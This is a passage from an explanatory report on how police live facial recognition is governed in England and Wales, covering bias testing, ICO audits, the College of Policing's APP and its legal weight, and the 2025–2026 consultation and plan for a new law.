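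The National Physical Laboratory also showed how the length of a watchlist affects fairness. At a threshold of 50 and with a list of 18,000 people, it expected a false alert for one passer-by in 1,900, well within the College's ceiling. But the rate for Black women was about one in 375, so the laboratory judged the system inequitable. With a list of 1,800, the rate for Black women fell to about one in 3,700, and the laboratory judged the same software equitable at the same threshold. These estimates are rough, since only ten volunteers had false alerts at that threshold, but they suggest that a force should test its system at the list length it uses, and test again if its lists grow.

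Essex Police stopped using LFR after its 77th deployment, on 26 August 2025. It said that one study had pointed to potential bias and the other had not, and that it had paused to work on the software with the supplier. It started again in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports Corsight's announcement that the system had since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. That is a good record on false alerts, but the Cambridge finding was about whom the system recognises correctly, which a count of false matches does not measure.

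### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) began auditing police facial recognition in 2025, starting with South Wales and Gwent. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* reported that the ICO found both forces had appropriate data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). The ICO (2025) cautioned that this did not amount to approval for other forces.

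In March 2026 the ICO published audits of Essex and Leicestershire, although Leicestershire was using only retrospective facial recognition, which searches a database for a face from an existing image. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reported good practice at both forces, but found that they could improve staff training and do more to keep their policies up to date. It said every force should routinely test for bias, whether from the software's design, the training data or the make-up of the watchlist. An audit of West Yorkshire Police followed in June.

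The regulator depends partly on what the police and the Home Office tell it. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier about bias in the software for retrospective searches of the Police National Database, despite its regular contact with both. Its audits of Essex Police (2026) and West Yorkshire Police (2026) are also a limited check on ground 5, because they were carried out with the forces' consent and covered data protection, not the equality duty. Essex received a "reasonable" level of assurance for LFR while its deployments were on hold over possible bias.

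On 18 August 2026 the ICO published its overall findings from five forces. According to Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, the ICO described compliance as "inconsistent overall" and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Forces needed clearer senior oversight, better training and records, and more checks on accuracy and bias. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reported that compliance was better for LFR than for retrospective searches, but the deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said that "significant improvements are still needed."

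## How the national guidance was made and what legal force it has

After the Court of Appeal's ruling in August 2020, the police needed clearer rules on who could go on a watchlist and where cameras could go. The court held that a force's own policies can count as "law" for Article 8, provided the force publishes them. The judges said it was not for them to decide whether the rules had to be national or could be local, but that it "may be prudent" for local policies to be consistent. They suggested that the Home Secretary could amend the Surveillance Camera Code to achieve this.

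Each force could therefore write its own policy, and a national body could publish guidance to keep the policies consistent, without new legislation.

### From the ruling to the APP

The Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who advises on the Code but cannot enforce it, had published national guidance on police facial recognition in March 2019. The judges found that this guidance did not tell forces what their policies should contain on either the "who" or the "where" question. In December 2020 the Commissioner issued new guidance, *Facing the Camera*, and in 2021 the Information Commissioner published an opinion on LFR in public places.

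The College of Policing, the Home Office and policing experts then drafted the APP. The College consulted the public on the draft from 17 May to 27 June 2021. Its notice, *Police use of live facial recognition technology* (2021), said that the Court of Appeal had found "a sufficient legislative framework" for LFR but had identified issues to address. This summary was generous, because the judges had called the legal framework insufficient, although they did not say that an Act had to fill the gap.

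The notice and the final APP tell chief officers, in almost the same words, to write policy and operational documents in line with the APP. The College therefore meant from the start to set a national framework and leave much of the detail to forces. The notice mentioned looking for suspects, people wanted by the courts and vulnerable people, such as those who are missing. The final APP also covers victims, witnesses and associates, the category that later drew the most criticism.

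When the College of Policing published the Authorised Professional Practice (APP) on 22 March 2022, it said it had consulted the public, the police, regulators and campaign groups. *Consultation on Live facial recognition Authorised Professional Practice* (2021) is the campaign group Privacy International's response to the draft, written on the College's form.

The Home Secretary also amended the Surveillance Camera Code, with effect from January 2022. Under the amended Code, chief officers should publish the categories of people on their watchlists and their criteria for when and where to use LFR, but they choose the categories and criteria themselves. The judges had suggested the Code as a place for national rules, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it. The more detailed rules went into the APP, which Parliament does not vote on.

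### What the College took from *Bridges* and what it added

The College of Policing says it took the August 2020 judgment into account, along with opinions and guidance from the two commissioners. The judgment's influence is clearest in the location test, the deletion of unmatched templates and the instructions on checking software for bias. The College also mentions *Bridges* when it explains why the APP does not cover tracking a person from camera to camera. The claimant had raised the possibility of the police connecting LFR to a national network of CCTV systems.

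Other rules go beyond what the judges required, including those on getting a superintendent's written approval, publishing a register of deployments, assessing the effect on the local community and involving the elected police and crime commissioner. The College notes that its 31-day limit for keeping false alerts matches the usual retention period for CCTV.

The College relies partly on tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for its guidance on accuracy. It refers forces to a document from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, for advice on public engagement.

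These additions are mostly sensible, but they make the APP a different standard from the judgment. A force could answer the judges' objections and still fall short of the APP. Copying the APP's example categories into its policy also wouldn't guarantee that a force used LFR proportionately on a particular day.

### What binds a force

Four kinds of rules apply to a police force using LFR, with different legal weight.

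| Rules | Who makes them | What the force must do | What happens if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts of Parliament, including the Human Rights Act 1998, Data Protection Act 2018 and Equality Act 2010 | Parliament | Comply | A court can declare its use of LFR unlawful, and the Information Commissioner can enforce data protection law |
| Surveillance Camera Code | The Home Secretary, with the approval of both Houses | Have regard to it | No automatic liability, but a court may take into account a failure to have regard to it |
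| APP on LFR | The College of Policing | Officers are expected to have regard to it | No automatic liability |
| The force's own policy | The chief officer | Follow it unless there is good reason not to | A court may hold that the force acted unlawfully |

The second and third rows look alike, but section 33 of the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 imposes the duty to have regard to the Code, while the College of Policing itself sets the expectation for the APP, in *Using APP*. The College's guidance can have more force. The College says that its vetting APP, "unlike most other APPs", comes with a Code of Practice that legally requires chief constables to give it due regard. The APP on LFR has no equivalent code of its own, although it draws on the Surveillance Camera Code.

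The legal consequences of departing from the APP depend on which part a force ignores. A force that let inspectors approve every deployment, urgent or not, would depart from the APP, but no Act requires a superintendent's approval, so a claimant would struggle to win on that point alone. If a force dropped the location test and put nothing in its place, it would have the same gap as South Wales Police had in 2020, and a claimant could then rely on Article 8, whatever the status of the APP. In either case, a force that had recorded a good reason for its choice would be in a stronger position than one that had never considered the guidance.

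Following the APP does not guarantee that a force is acting lawfully. The College warns that the APP is no substitute for expert legal advice and tells chief officers to make sure they have a legal basis for each use of LFR. When the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's use of LFR in *Thompson and Carlo* in 2026, it examined the force's own policy.

The College tells forces to publish their policy documents "unless doing so would compromise operational policing tactics". But the Court of Appeal accepted local policies as law only if forces publish them, so a force that used this exception to withhold its criteria for choosing people or locations could not rely on those criteria to meet the Article 8 test. A force need not reveal who is on a watchlist, because the judges recognised that the police may sometimes refuse to confirm or deny information.

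### What the APP does not cover

The APP covers the open use of LFR by police forces to find people on a watchlist. It does not cover:

- retrospective facial recognition;
- searches that an officer starts by photographing someone with a phone;
- tracking a person's movements across several camera systems;
- LFR that private companies or other public bodies operate, or police data-sharing with them;
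- police LFR on video feeds from cameras that those organisations run;
- covert use.

There are good reasons for some of these exclusions. In a phone search, an officer chooses to check a particular person, whereas LFR scans everyone who passes. Covert surveillance has its own authorisation system under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. The College warns that officers can use an overt camera system in a way that amounts to covert surveillance, so they need to know when that Act applies.

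The exclusion of video feeds is harder to defend, because the effect on a passer-by may be much the same whether the police or a shopping centre owns the camera. The College says that involving outside organisations raises extra data protection questions, and refers forces to the Information Commissioner's opinion. That opinion may help with data protection, but forces cannot assume that applying the APP's rules to this kind of LFR is enough.

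### Is guidance enough?

*Catt*, a case about police records on a peace campaigner, supports the argument for guidance. The Supreme Court accepted a framework made up of a general data protection Act, a statutory code on police information and administrative guidance. Lord Sumption said the variety of possible situations made "complete codification impossible". He thought the law did not need to answer every question in advance, as long as people could apply its principles predictably.

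The previous government took a similar position, telling the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that existing oversight of facial recognition was sufficient, Computer Weekly reported. The rules it cited included the common law, data protection, equality and human rights law, the APP and forces' own policies.

Guidance should also be easier to update than an Act. The College says the APP will evolve as law, technology and accepted uses change. But the rules on watchlists and locations have stayed essentially the same since 2022, despite new tests of the software and much longer watchlists in London.

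Critics of relying on guidance object first that Parliament has not decided the matter. Big Brother Watch's *Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) says that facial recognition has spread through police forces and private companies without legislation specifically governing it. The College can consult widely, but its members are not accountable to voters for deciding how much surveillance the public should accept.

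The Local Government Association, which represents councils, said the patchwork of legislation and guidance was no longer fit for purpose, according to Local Government Lawyer's *LGA calls for consolidated legal safeguards for police use of facial recognition*. It warned that public trust and local accountability were at risk without clearer national rules.

Oversight is also fragmented. The Home Office's *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* lists the College among seven kinds of bodies with a role, including the Information Commissioner, the police inspectorate and the Forensic Science Regulator. The Home Office admits in the same document that the arrangement is difficult to understand. The combined post of Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner went to William Webster, a professor at the University of Stirling, in November 2025. Biometric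 Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reported that the biometrics role had by then been empty for almost a year.

Someone can support both the APP and legislation. Fraser Sampson, the Commissioner when the APP came out, disliked its category for witnesses, but said in *The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's response to the College of Policing* that he was pleased the College had published guidance with a commitment to lawful and ethical use. Webster (2026) argued in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* that a new law must include a regulatory regime that puts principles such as necessity into practice.

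The case for a statute is strong on enforcement and democratic approval. The claim that a statute would limit the police more than guidance does is weaker, because the protection people gained would depend on what the Act said. Parliament could authorise broad watchlists, including lists of witnesses, and British courts cannot strike down an Act. Campaigners could then find it harder to challenge a category of people in the Act than the same category in a force's policy.

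### The consultation on a new law

On 4 December 2025, the Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework. The policing minister said the government wanted to support the adoption of facial recognition with a clearer framework (Jones, 2025, *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*). The Home Office's consultation paper, *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025), cited 962 arrests that the Metropolitan Police made using live facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025.

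Ministers therefore wanted a law partly so that the police could use the technology more, while many campaigners wanted one to restrict it. The disagreement grew in January 2026, when the government announced a major expansion before the consultation had closed. Ruth Ehrlich of Liberty (2026) said that ministers were undermining their own consultation. The legal reform charity JUSTICE asked the government to pause its planned roll-out of 40 LFR vans until the outcome of the consultation. It also wanted ministers to remove clauses from the Crime and Policing Bill, including one on police access to driving licence photographs, because they pre-empted the consultation.

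Other respondents focused more on the design of the law. The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) welcomed greater clarity but said that data protection law must remain central. Gikay (2026), in a submission from Brunel University, supported a law that also covered other biometric technologies, as long as it regulated each technology in proportion to its benefits and risks.

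The consultation closed on 12 February 2026. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the Home Office received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 separate emails, and did not treat them as representative of public opinion. It also drew on a nationally representative survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales.

The Home Office had promised a response within 12 weeks but took about 38. In June, digital rights groups sent it a joint letter setting out the "minimum, necessary" protections they wanted, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). In July, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told a parliamentary committee that the government would put the rules into a police reform bill but was still working on the details, Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*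 reported.

### The government's plan of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the government committed to legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies that use facial recognition and similar technologies. A new independent body would take over and expand existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards.

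The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that, in extreme cases, the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government would consult the body on a new statutory code of practice, which all forces "must abide by". That sounds stronger than the present duty to have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code, but whether it is will depend on the wording of the bill. Businesses that use facial recognition against crime would have a separate code.

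Two of the proposed requirements resemble rules in the APP. The government wants the law to require facial recognition to be intelligence-led and proportionate, so that police use it only when they believe wanted people "could be present in an area". This standard may be easier to meet than the APP's location test, which requires reasonable grounds for suspicion.

The other requirement is rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. The APP already tells forces to test suppliers' claims, but a legal duty backed by a regulator would be harder for a force to neglect.

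Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November. He had watched recent LFR deployments and seen that practice differed between forces, which suggests that the APP has not fully achieved its aim of national consistency. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked which safeguards the government would put in the Act and which it would leave to the code. He also asked how it would define necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether each technology worked and was acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise.

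His first question matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act. They could update a code to cover new uses, such as the facial recognition on drones and body-worn cameras that Webster expects. But if the main limits on watchlists and locations were only in the code, Parliament would have less control over later changes to them.

The Home Office did not mention the College in its announcement, so the future of the APP is unclear. The statutory code could replace it, or the College could rewrite it as practical advice on following the code. Webster's question about how national operational standards will emerge suggests the government has not settled this. Until a new law takes effect, forces still have the existing Acts, the Surveillance Camera Code, the APP and their own policies.

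The government plans to legislate through the Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet laid before Parliament when Webster made his statement. On 25 November the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology. The committee's *New inquiry* (2026) says the inquiry will examine whether new technologies are delivering their intended benefits, and notes concerns about possible bias in facial recognition.
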